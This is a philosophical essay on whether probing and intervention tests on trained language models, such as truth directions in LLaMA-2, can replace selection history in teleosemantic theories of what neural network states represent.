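# Present-moment tests and selection history in theories of what neural networks represent

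## What the question is and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes an animal's internal state about one thing and not another. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers can record and change. Teleosemantics, one family of theories, holds that a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to indicate or guide, so what it is about depends on its history. Researchers who study networks mostly test what the states of the finished system do. The dispute is over whether such tests can take the place of selection history, or whether anyone who relies on them has adopted a different theory without saying so.

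### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the LLaMA-2 family of language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. They gave the models short true or false statements, such as that Denver is in Vietnam or that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. For each statement, they recorded the several thousand numbers that one layer of the network computed, which together define a point in a space with that many dimensions. They then calculated the average point of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average point of the false ones, μ⁻. The arrow from μ⁻ to μ⁺, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is what people call a truth direction. To classify a new statement, one checks how far along the arrow its point lies.

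The arrow also affects the output. Marks and Tegmark showed the models a few Spanish-English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabelled one. Adding the arrow to the network's numbers for a false translation pushed the answer towards TRUE. In the largest model, adding an arrow computed from statements about cities and their negations closed 81% of the gap between how the model treated false and true translations. Subtracting it from the numbers for true translations closed 95% of the gap in the other direction.

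The truth direction might only mark likely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France a higher probability than any other country, which would make the sentence false. Among negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, and directions computed from likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this sort. Those directions were still surprisingly good at changing the model's answers, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. Wording alone does not explain the truth directions' accuracy either. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a predictor that saw only the words of negated translations scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published truth directions had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

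Common assertion is much harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate truth from common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) explains why more data of the same kind will not help much. Finding a truth direction requires statements with undisputed labels, and those are mostly statements that nearly everyone accepts. On such data, "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks" would each score as well as "true".

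They also say that one sentence in an existing dataset of scientific facts, a list of the five human senses, is not unambiguously true. Suppose it is false, and a model's numbers for it fall on the true side of the direction. The state is then in error if the direction represents truth, but correct if it represents what people commonly assert. Since the numbers are the same either way, what would make the direction represent truth rather than common assertion?

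*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It reports that a direction for what people of a past era believed is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. But today's texts presumably reject most of those beliefs, so the result does not show whether the truth direction represents truth or what today's texts assert.

### What training does to a network

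A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and combines them, and passes a new list on. The multipliers are the network's weights. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed after training. The lists the layers produce are the network's activations, which change with every input. Researchers call a direction or pattern in the activations a feature when it varies with some property of the input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict such a property from the activations. The truth direction is a feature in this sense, but calling it a feature does not settle whether it represents anything.

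A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of activations for each. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows the usual practice of reading the activations at the last token. Information in these models flows only forwards along the text, so only the last position can draw on the whole statement.

No engineer writes a truth direction into the network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process that produces such things. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function turns the result into a single number, which is high when the token that really came next had received a low probability. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, then works out for each weight w how the loss L would change if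 w went up slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of each step. After many such steps the weights give good predictions, and any features the network has by then result from those steps and its initial weights.

Pre-training is this process run over an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers to questions, and often on answers that people have ranked for helpfulness or honesty. Pre-training favours matching what people wrote, while human ranking can also favour getting the facts right. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that this later stage is where a language model's states could acquire the function of representing the world outside the text.

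A truth direction can persist through both stages. *Social Priors* (2026) reports one that its researchers computed on Qwen3-32B and applied unchanged in 15 models. It separated true from false statements with a score between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. Anyone explaining such a direction by its past therefore has to decide which part of that past counts.

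### What a frog gets wrong

Philosophers developed the vocabulary for this question by studying simpler creatures, especially the frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system produces an internal signal and its tongue shoots out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to explain two terms. The visual system is the producer of the signal, and the motor machinery that acts on the signal is the consumer. In a language model, the earlier layers produce the activations in which researchers find the truth direction, and the later layers consume them.

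The content of the signal is what it is about, or what has to be the case for it to be correct. The content might be that a fly is there. If the frog then shoots out its tongue at a dark pellet, the signal misrepresents, because no fly is there. A signal that misrepresents still has content, unlike a pebble, which can't be wrong about flies because it isn't about anything.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the stock example of smoke, which carries information about fire. In the strict sense used by the philosopher Fred Dretske, nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. Representations can be false but information in this sense cannot, so representing something must involve more than carrying information about it.

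It is hard to say what more representation requires. Bees sometimes cause the frog's signal. If the signal's content were simply whatever causes it, the content would be "fly or bee", as Millière and Buckner point out, and a frog that snapped at a bee would have made no mistake. The same would be true of anything else that caused the signal, so the signal could never be wrong.

The usual solution is to appeal to function, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. There are two notions of function, and it matters a good deal which one a theory uses. A selected-effect function, also called an etiological function, is what an item did in the past that explains why it exists or persists. The frog's ancestors ate because their visual systems picked out prey, and that is why frogs have such visual systems now. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will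 snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs. Their visual systems still have the function of picking out prey but are failing to perform it.

An item's causal-role function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever its history. On the simplest version of this idea, a damaged part that can no longer make its contribution no longer has the function, so it cannot malfunction. Some defenders reply that malfunction is just a departure from what is statistically typical.

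However, function does not always settle what a system represents. Jerry Fodor, a critic of teleosemantics, imagined a frog in surroundings where every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Whenever the frog's ancestors snapped, their visual systems picked out both a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. Was the system selected to detect flies, or to detect small, dark, moving things? Teleosemantic theorists give conflicting answers, some based on what the consumer needed (food) and others on what the producer could respond to (shape and motion).

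Fodor's assumption is unrealistic for the frog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, but something close to it ordinarily holds for the truth direction. In simple factual statements, what is true and what people commonly assert nearly always coincide.

### Two answers

On the historical answer, the direction represents truth if training selected it for marking truth. The activations must meet a history condition, which requires that past selection or learning gave them this function. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible history of this kind. False statements tend to cluster. In a body of news articles, the chance that two reported events from the same article were both false was about twice what it would be if falsehoods were distributed at random. A network that registers a falsehood early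 in a text can therefore better predict the rest.

Ravfogel and colleagues put a number on the benefit in a toy world, where each text makes two factual claims. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise the text fills in both at random. When there are very many possible answers, a network that registers which kind of text it has in front of it lowers its loss on the second claim by

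H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This comes to one bit when half the texts are truthful, and to about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, so a truth direction may exist because it lowered the loss during training. But in the toy world the "true" answer is the answer that occurs most often in the training text, so this history can explain why the direction arose without showing whether it arose for tracking truth or for tracking frequency.

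The other answer is that the information the direction carries now and its current effects are enough for it to represent truth. A probe can use the direction to tell whether a statement is true, later layers use it, and changing it changes the output as expected. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this approach into formal criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. These checks are present-moment tests, which need only the trained network, its inputs and outputs, and interventions on its activations.

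Present-moment tests are practical because few people outside a company that trains a model can study how training went. They also let a researcher write statements that training rarely supplied, such as popular errors and truths that hardly anyone asserts, and see which direction the activations move.

Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same result. If a direction in a network's activations classifies popular errors as true, one researcher can report that it represents common assertion, and another that it represents truth and is sometimes wrong. Millière and Buckner accept tests of whether an activation pattern carries information and whether the network uses it, but hold that these tests do not by themselves establish that the pattern can be correct or incorrect. They argue that establishing this requires a theory of what the pattern has the function of being about, and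 such theories typically appeal to a history of selection.

### Two ways to replace history

The claim that present-moment tests can replace history has two easily confused readings. On the first, content still depends on history, and the tests are evidence about that history. This kind of inference is ordinary. Nobody watched the frog's visual system evolve, and what it does today is a large part of the evidence for what it was selected to do.

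For the truth direction, the inference would be roughly that it separates true from false statements and later layers use it in a way that improves predictions, so it is unlikely to be an accident, and training probably built it and kept it for this effect. The inference could fail if the direction is a by-product of some other feature that lowered the loss, or if later layers began to use it only during fine-tuning. Even with a perfect record of training, we could not tell whether the direction represents truth or common assertion if the two never differed in a way that affected training.

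The other reading is that the tests are a new definition of content. Any state that passes them then has the content by definition, whatever its past and even if it has none, so nothing needs to be inferred. Some philosophers have openly accepted much of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that still link content to function but tie function to what would contribute to an organism's fitness, or to its regular contributions to goals such as survival. Past selection plays little or no role in these theories.

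Paternity tests show the difference between evidence that something is true and what makes it true. A DNA match is excellent evidence that a man is a child's father, but it isn't what makes him the father, since his identical twin would match just as well. A court can rely on the test without changing the meaning of "father". If it ruled that any man who matches is a father, it would change that meaning, and the twin would count as a father even if he had been abroad when the child was conceived.

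Each reading is open to a different kind of criticism. If the tests are evidence, critics can ask how often they mislead. Networks are unusually good subjects for studying this, because researchers can run the same tests on an untrained network, follow a feature through a training run, or change the training and see how the feature changes. If the tests are a definition, they cannot mislead about content, since there is no further fact for them to get wrong. Critics would have to argue that the new notion of representation is a poor one, for example because it counts too many things as representations or cannot distinguish an error about truth from a correct report of what people assert.

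Someone can switch from one reading to the other within a single argument. For example, they might call the five-senses case an error because training selected the direction to track truth, then say that history is unnecessary because the tests are enough. But their reason for calling the case an error already relies on history.

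## What selection history does in theories of content

Calling the five-senses case an error about truth requires a standard that the model's activations have failed to meet. Teleosemantic theories base that standard on past events, though their defenders disagree about which events count. The same disagreements arise for neural networks, where the relevant past is the training run.

### Five theories and a frog

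Karen Neander defined selected-effect functions for body parts in 1991, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. On her definition, a part's function is an effect that helped an organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the part. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept their owners alive by pumping it. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't a function because the noise didn't help those ancestors pass on their genes.

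In 1986, Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. This allows for errors, which his strict notion of information rules out. For a time he also held that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could have states with a definite content. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still thought that content that explains behaviour has to come from learning.

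Ruth Millikan puts more weight on the consumer. In her account, a signal means whatever it had to correspond to, on past occasions, for the consumer's response to help consumers of that kind survive and spread. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when a slap coincided with danger, so a slap means that there is danger at that place and time. Slaps need not be reliable, as long as they coincided with danger often enough for the divers to benefit. By the same reasoning, the frog's signal means that frog food is present, because the tongue-darting machinery spread by getting frogs fed.

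David Papineau also looks at use, but he begins with desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it, either through evolution or through reward during an individual's life. The content of a belief is the condition under which actions based on it are guaranteed to satisfy the desires it works with. If a hungry person walks to the fridge, the belief behind the walk is that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which the walk would satisfy the desire to eat. This account is awkward to apply to a language model, which has no obvious desires, though in 2016 Papineau proposed a more general account for systems without them.

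In Neander's own theory of perception, what a signal represents depends on what the system producing it was selected to respond to. Evolution can only select a visual system for sensitivities it has, and no frog's eye responds to nutritional value. Frogs' eyes did respond to small, dark, moving things, so the signal represents those. On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a moving pellet makes no perceptual mistake, but a frog with a damaged thalamus does when it snaps at a hand.

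Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts with the outcomes that a system produces. An outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it from a range of inputs and conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The system must also produce the outcome through inner states that carry information about the environment, mirror its structure, or stand in some other relation to it that the system can exploit. Finally, the outcome must have been stabilised by natural selection, individual learning, or its past contribution to the system's survival. A designer's purpose can take the place of these processes, so the theory does not strictly require a history of selection.

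### A standard of error

Suppose pollution has damaged the eyes of most frogs in a pond, and they now snap at anything. By a statistical standard, where "normal" means what most of these frogs do, nothing is wrong with them. A historical standard gives the more natural answer that most of them are malfunctioning, because their visual systems no longer do what earlier visual systems were selected for doing. Someone who prefers the statistical standard can reply that the comparison should include all frogs over many generations, but that makes the standard partly historical.

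The statistical view has more trouble with a single trained network, because there may be no wider population to compare it with. A model's activations might fall on the false side of the truth direction for most true statements about medieval Georgian law. Each case would then be normal for the model on that subject, but if training selected the direction for tracking truth, all of them would be errors, however common.

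This standard is descriptive. A pineal gland that has stopped secreting melatonin fails to do what such glands were selected to do, whether or not anyone thinks it ought to do better. Activations can fail in the same way, so the historical theory does not require a network to care about getting things right.

But we can't say that a state is wrong without saying what it is wrong about, so selection history must also help determine what the state is about.

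### One property among many

Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be a clear example.

Dretske came to think it wasn't clear whether bacteria misled by a bar magnet misrepresent anything. If the function of their internal magnets is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, the bar magnet causes an error. But if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets have worked perfectly and the bacteria are just unlucky. Evolution selected for both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. Adding a second sense doesn't help much. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, one could still say that their inner state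 had the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required an unlimited ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, which would leave no fixed list of nearby signs for the state to represent.

Neander has a different solution, based on the order of explanation. Eyes respond to objects by responding to the light that objects reflect, so any selection for one response was also selection for the other. But evolution favoured responding to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the content is the object.

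Two philosophers can agree about every event in a creature's past and still disagree about the content of its mental states. Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

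Pietroski thinks it obvious that B represents red. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk over to a red flag planted in a crowd of them. On Millikan's theory B represents the absence of snorf, because climbing helped the kimu only when snorf were absent. She accepts this result. On Neander's theory it represents red, because the mechanism responded to red. Deciding between these answers requires a rule about which link in the causal chain fixes the content, and even a complete record of kimu evolution would not supply that rule.

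### An account of why the state is there

The heart's selected-effect function explains why animals have hearts, which even an exact description of how a heart moves blood could leave out. Selected-effect functions also separate what an item is for from its side effects and lucky accidents. If a stone happens to block a leak in a boat, it helps keep the boat afloat, but that is not why the stone exists or, so far, why it is in the boat.

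An item may persist for a different reason than the one that explains its origin. Natural selection first favoured the wings of penguins' ancestors for flying, but penguins now use theirs to swim. Some philosophers, including Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith, therefore tie function to recent selection. Selection can continue even after every member of a species has a trait, by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

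The same question arises for a language model trained in two stages. A truth direction may have arisen in pre-training because it helped predict text, and then survived fine-tuning. *Social Priors* found that fine-tuning did not degrade such a direction. This would be recent selection if fine-tuning kept the direction because it helped produce good answers, but not if fine-tuning simply had no effect on it.

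### Gradient descent as a kind of selection

Most teleosemantic theorists have not required selected items to have offspring, so the comparison between training and evolution can hold even though nothing in a training run has offspring. Papineau and Dretske allow learning to create functions, and Garson has argued that selection needs only differential retention, where some items last and others don't. Training fits this fairly well. A network's random initial weights produce many weak, accidental patterns of activation, and training strengthens some of them while others fade.

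Still, evolution tries out variants and keeps some, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change each weight before changing it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, grant that training is less clearly a case of the relevant kind of selection than of learning. But they suggest that it involves such selection at least as much as the making of other human artefacts does, since developers make many design choices.

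Of Shea's three stabilising processes, learning is the closest match to neural network training, since gradient descent acts on individual weights. The other two have loose counterparts, since developers keep some models and discard others, and a model that works well stays in use. But these processes act on whole models. Discarding a model discards its truth direction along with everything else, so it is hard to see how such processes could give one feature a function that another feature in the same model lacks.

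To see what its updates do to a producer and a consumer, take a toy network with two weights. It receives a signal s, which is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The producer multiplies s by its weight u to get an activation, a = u · s. The consumer multiplies a by its own weight v and converts the result into a probability p that the answer is TRUE. The training label y is 1 for TRUE and 0 for FALSE. With the usual loss for a task of this sort, and η again setting the size of each step, the updates are

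u_new = u − η (p − y) v s

v_new = v − η (p − y) u s

If both weights start at 0.1 and η is also 0.1, one true statement labelled TRUE raises each weight to about 0.105. Each weight's update has the other weight as a factor. If v were zero, the activation would have no effect on the consumer's output, and u would not change however informative the signal was. So training builds the producer in this network only to the extent that the consumer uses what it produces. This makes it difficult to assign the selection history to just one of them, as the frog debate encourages us to do.

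Suppose someone replaces s with its average over an equal number of true and false statements, which is 0. This intervention, called an ablation, removes the information about truth. Both updates are then 0, so training never builds the component.

This suggests a definition of "selected for" in training, though it is a reconstruction that Millikan, Neander and Shea do not themselves give. Training selected a component for carrying information about a property Z if removing only that information during training would have caused the updates to build the component less strongly or fail to keep it. A small change in the updates is not enough, since almost any interference would cause one. Suppose an activation carries information about a statement's length only as a by-product of carrying information about its truth. If removing the length information makes no difference to the updates, training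 did not select the activation for carrying it.

The word "kept" matters because updates become small once a network does well. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w_new = (1 − ηλ) w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here λ sets the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, a weight that makes no difference to the loss falls to about 37% of its size after 100,000 steps. A useful weight persists because the second term counteracts the decay. This resembles the selection that maintains a trait after it has spread through a whole species.

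The reconstruction leaves open how long to follow the consequences of removing the information. If the information is missing from the start of training, the network may find another way to do the same job. The real component would then count as having no function just because a substitute was possible, which is absurd, since the heart's function is to pump blood even if another organ could have evolved to do it. It seems better to remove the information at a given moment in the actual run and compare the next updates.

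### When training can't tell two properties apart

Suppose that, in the training data, people commonly assert every true statement and no false ones. Labeling the statements with ones and zeros for truth then gives the same list as labeling them for common assertion. A researcher would therefore use the same list to remove information about either one from the activations, and the same procedure would leave the same activations and produce the same updates. So training selected for the same thing under either description.

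In the toy network, for example, s is just a number, so both update formulas stay the same whether we read "+1" as "true" or "commonly asserted".

The trained network will still respond in a particular way to a true statement that hardly anyone asserts. That response depends on the network's initial weights, its design and the order of its training examples, as well as on the data. A present-moment test can show how the activations respond, but no training update favoured that response, so someone who accepts the history condition cannot determine the content from the test result alone.

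Real training data are not this tidy, and rare exceptions may be enough to separate truth from common assertion. If the two differ in only one example in a thousand, a billion training examples still include a million in which they differ. Whether those examples separate the two depends on which property the training target follows in them, and for language models that is the most contentious part of the dispute.

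Neander might resist the conclusion even if the two properties always coincide. She separates light from objects by asking which response was a means to the other, and this can distinguish properties that always occur together, which is an advantage over the counterfactual reading. Perhaps the network responds to common assertion as a means of responding to truth. But that claim has to be true, and training could as easily produce the reverse, where the network tracks truth because it helps predict what people assert.

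In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about whether content is determinate, because they think such metaphysical worries are misguided if theories of content are scientific theories. That seems reasonable for the frog, since biologists can explain tongue-darting without settling whether the signal means "fly" or "food". It seems less reasonable for the truth direction, because someone who wants to use that direction to catch popular errors has a practical reason to care whether it tracks truth or what people commonly say.

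### Do language models meet the history condition?

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

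They think the first condition is the easier one. People write about the world because they live in it, so text carries information about the world, and a model trained on text has an indirect link to whatever the text is about. Most people have a similarly indirect link to enriched uranium, because they have never been near any, but they can still think about it.

The history condition is harder to meet, because pre-training scores a model only on the next token. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* sets out to refute, among other challenges, the claim that language models don't represent the world because nobody trains them to. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. A model might have the ultimate function of describing the world accurately if training favoured states that helped it do so by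 predicting tokens.

Their main argument uses a hypothetical case of fine-tuning in which judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then use direct preference optimisation to make the chosen answers more likely. This training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model doesn't have to be especially accurate for its states to acquire this function. A state with that function misrepresents when it leads to a false answer.

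It is worth looking at the loss in this method:

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log (π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

x is the question, y₁ is the answer the judge preferred, and y₂ is the one the judge rejected. π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

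The facts do not appear in this formula and affect the updates only through the judge's choice of which answer is y₁. This does no harm in the example from *The Vector Grounding Problem*, because the judges choose the more truthful answer. But suppose a judge believes the popular but false story that Einstein failed maths at school. The judge prefers the answer that repeats the story, and the updates make that answer more likely even though it is false.

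This is one reason to take seriously the less favourable conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper also starts from teleosemantics, but argues that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear with which), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's ratings of answers.

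The strength of the case for "belief" over "truth" depends on the judges. If they check their answers against good sources, their beliefs will rarely differ from the truth, and the differences will often be haphazard, with one judge's mistake cancelling another's. Tracking truth may then be the best way for the model to match the ratings. If the judges share a mistake, the model matches their ratings best by making the same mistake. The history condition may therefore favour "truth" for some subjects and "belief" for others within one model, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* limits its conclusion to domains where the ratings emphasised factual accuracy.

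The argument is more tentative for pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are vastly more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network that works out the situation behind a text can predict the text more efficiently than one that memorises strings of words. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board.

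The Othello result is good evidence that the network uses the information, but weaker evidence that the content concerns a board. In Othello, the moves so far determine the position. "This square is mine" and "the transcript is of the type that leaves this square mine" are therefore true in exactly the same cases in every possible game, including every training game, so no update could have favoured one over the other. A defender can reply that the two descriptions pick out the same structure and that it doesn't matter which we use. This may be right for Othello, but then the example is weak evidence that training on text gives states a function that reaches beyond text.

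Ordinary text has the opposite problem. What people write can differ from the facts, and when it does, the loss rewards predicting what they write. After "As a schoolboy, Einstein failed", the next word in many texts is "maths", so pre-training raises the probability of "maths". But a careful biography will continue differently from a list of inspiring anecdotes, so a model predicts better if it tracks both what is true and how reliable the text is. This is roughly the benefit that Ravfogel and colleagues measured in their toy world. Pre-training can therefore favour tracking truth as a means of predicting text. Whether that makes truth the content depends on the rule about means and ends that theorists dispute in the frog case.

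Theories that rely on structural correspondence face the same difficulty. If a model's activations for colour words mirror the relations between colours, Shea would still ask whether the model uses that correspondence to succeed at some task. In pre-training, the only explicit measure of success is whether the model predicted the text.

In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if language models have internal content, it may be partly or wholly alien, because the models' training pressures are so unlike ours. The truth direction might then represent something that matters for prediction but isn't close to either "true" or "commonly asserted", a possibility that neither side of this exchange favours. The history condition is compatible with such content, which would be much harder to discover because researchers normally start by choosing a human concept and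 looking for it in the activations.

### A connection borrowed from people

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining content in creatures without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, and Cojocariu thinks the theory loses its explanatory force in that case. On his view, a model's selection history connects it to the world only through human raters, whose own connection the model inherits.

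The objection is stronger given that teleosemantics aims to explain how content arises in a world without any. The functions it uses therefore can't depend on states that already have content. A fly feeds a frog whether or not anybody believes that flies are nutritious. But a rater's preference depends on what the rater believes, and beliefs have content, so an explanation of a model's content that starts from that preference is circular.

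*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes basic representations, whose content doesn't derive from other content, from non-basic ones, and places the states of language models in the second group. It uses this distinction against the more general charge that language models depend on humans, but the distinction can also answer the charge of circularity. On this view, evolution and learning explain how people's basic states got their content, and people then pass content on. The model's states can still be about the world without anybody interpreting them, just as a pupil's thoughts about uranium are still about uranium when the teacher is absent.

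I think this answers the charge of circularity. But a language model depends completely on such mediation, a difference that Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call substantial. The pupil also has eyes and hands, and has learned about cups and stairs by using them. If a system can borrow content only when it already has some of its own, the uranium example doesn't help the model. The example doesn't show whether borrowing has this requirement.

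Wojciech Kryszak, commenting under the blog post, raised a related point about a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune it until it works, and a person judges its success, as with a language model. Kryszak asked why the language model should have meaningful internal states and the controller should not.

A defender could accept that the controller has states with very modest content about temperature. But the comparison also shows what is unusual about preference tuning. The engineers choose a target temperature, and the oven's actual temperature then determines whether the controller has succeeded. A rater who prefers truthful answers has also chosen a goal, but the rater's opinion then determines whether each answer has met it. Cojocariu's objection gets its force from this deeper dependence on people.

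Some newer systems resemble the oven more closely. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language, and records of a robot's posture and movements. They argue that training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because those states help a robot bring about a particular result in the world. People still write the task descriptions, and a model that learns to copy recorded movements is judged against the recordings. But if training scores a robot on whether a cup actually ended up on the shelf, the cup's position can correct the robot even if everyone watching is mistaken about where the cup is.

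## Tests of information, use and misrepresentation in a finished network

A finished network carries no record of which updates built its truth direction or what those updates favoured, but Harding's framework doesn't need one. A pattern of activations represents a property, on this account, if it meets three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a task, and the activations for a particular input could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories, including consumer-based and producer-based teleosemantics, and admits that they do little to determine exactly which content a state has. The framework adds a way to test each criterion.

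### Cutting the network in two

In one of Harding's examples, BERT, an older language model, has been fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation can be correct only if something inside BERT represents parts of speech and incorrectly represented "waltzes" as a verb.

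To check, the researcher picks a layer and treats the network as two systems joined there. The upstream system, the producer, turns an input sentence s into activations h(s). The downstream system, the consumer, turns h(s) into the output, here a probability that the sentence is grammatical. Unlike a frog's eye and tongue, which are separate organs, these two systems can be divided at any layer the researcher chooses.

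The researcher also needs a set of inputs, a true label for each one (such as "noun" or "verb"), and a goodness measure. Harding uses "task" to mean the inputs and the goodness measure together.

The information criterion is the easiest to test. If Z is the label of a randomly chosen input, the activations carry this much information about it, in bits:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z), the entropy of the labels, is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Z | h) is hard to calculate directly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the loss gives an upper bound. If half the sentences in a set have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about whether the subject is singular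 or plural.

### Probes as stand-ins for later layers

A successful probe extracts the information, but the later layers may not. A researcher can list every multiplication those layers perform and still not know whether they distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. If every plausible way of reading the activations gives "plural", Harding counts the later layers as reading "plural" too.

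Harding suggests two constraints on which probes can plausibly stand in for the downstream system, and leaves the full list open. The probe should be linear, meaning roughly that it adds up the activations with fixed weights, because there is some evidence that networks read their own activations this way. It should also be no larger than necessary, since a powerful probe may learn to work out the label for itself. Hewitt and Liang check for this by shuffling the labels at random. A probe that still does well must have memorised the shuffled labels, and the downstream system presumably doesn't work by memorising.

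Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that even a good probe may draw the line between singular and plural in a different place from the network. Their method chooses the intervention without a probe, changing the activations in whatever direction most raises the score of one next word, such as "run", relative to another, such as "runs". This may be a good way to control a model, but it is a weaker test of use. Because the method picks each change for its effect on the output, a change in the output doesn't by itself show that the network normally relies on whether the subject is singular or plural.

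### Removing information about one property

Harding tests use with an intervention called ablate. Let h be the activations for some input, h′ the same activations after the researcher has changed them, and g a probe, so that g(h) is the set of probabilities the probe gives to the labels. The change meets the ablate condition if, for every successful probe among the stand-ins,

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

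Every probe has to become less certain. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that gives it 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. Even a drop from 99% to 98% is enough, because it raises the entropy to 0.14 bits. But turning a confident "singular" into an equally confident "plural" would not count, because the entropy would stay the same.

The condition covers every stand-in because the later layers might use the activations in a way that one probe doesn't capture. An intervention that disrupted the predictions of only that probe could leave the network's output unchanged, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information. In practice, Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample of the possible stand-ins.

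The opposite error is an intervention that removes too much. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer gives either word a higher probability. But the same activations may have carried information about the sentence's structure. If the intervention scrambled that too, the researcher can't tell which loss changed the output.

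Harding's control condition is meant to prevent this. For every other property Y, and every successful probe g_Y for it among the stand-ins,

D_KL( g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(h′) ) ≈ 0

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, departs from another, p:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when p and q are identical, and large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. So probes for other properties should give nearly the same results before and after the intervention.

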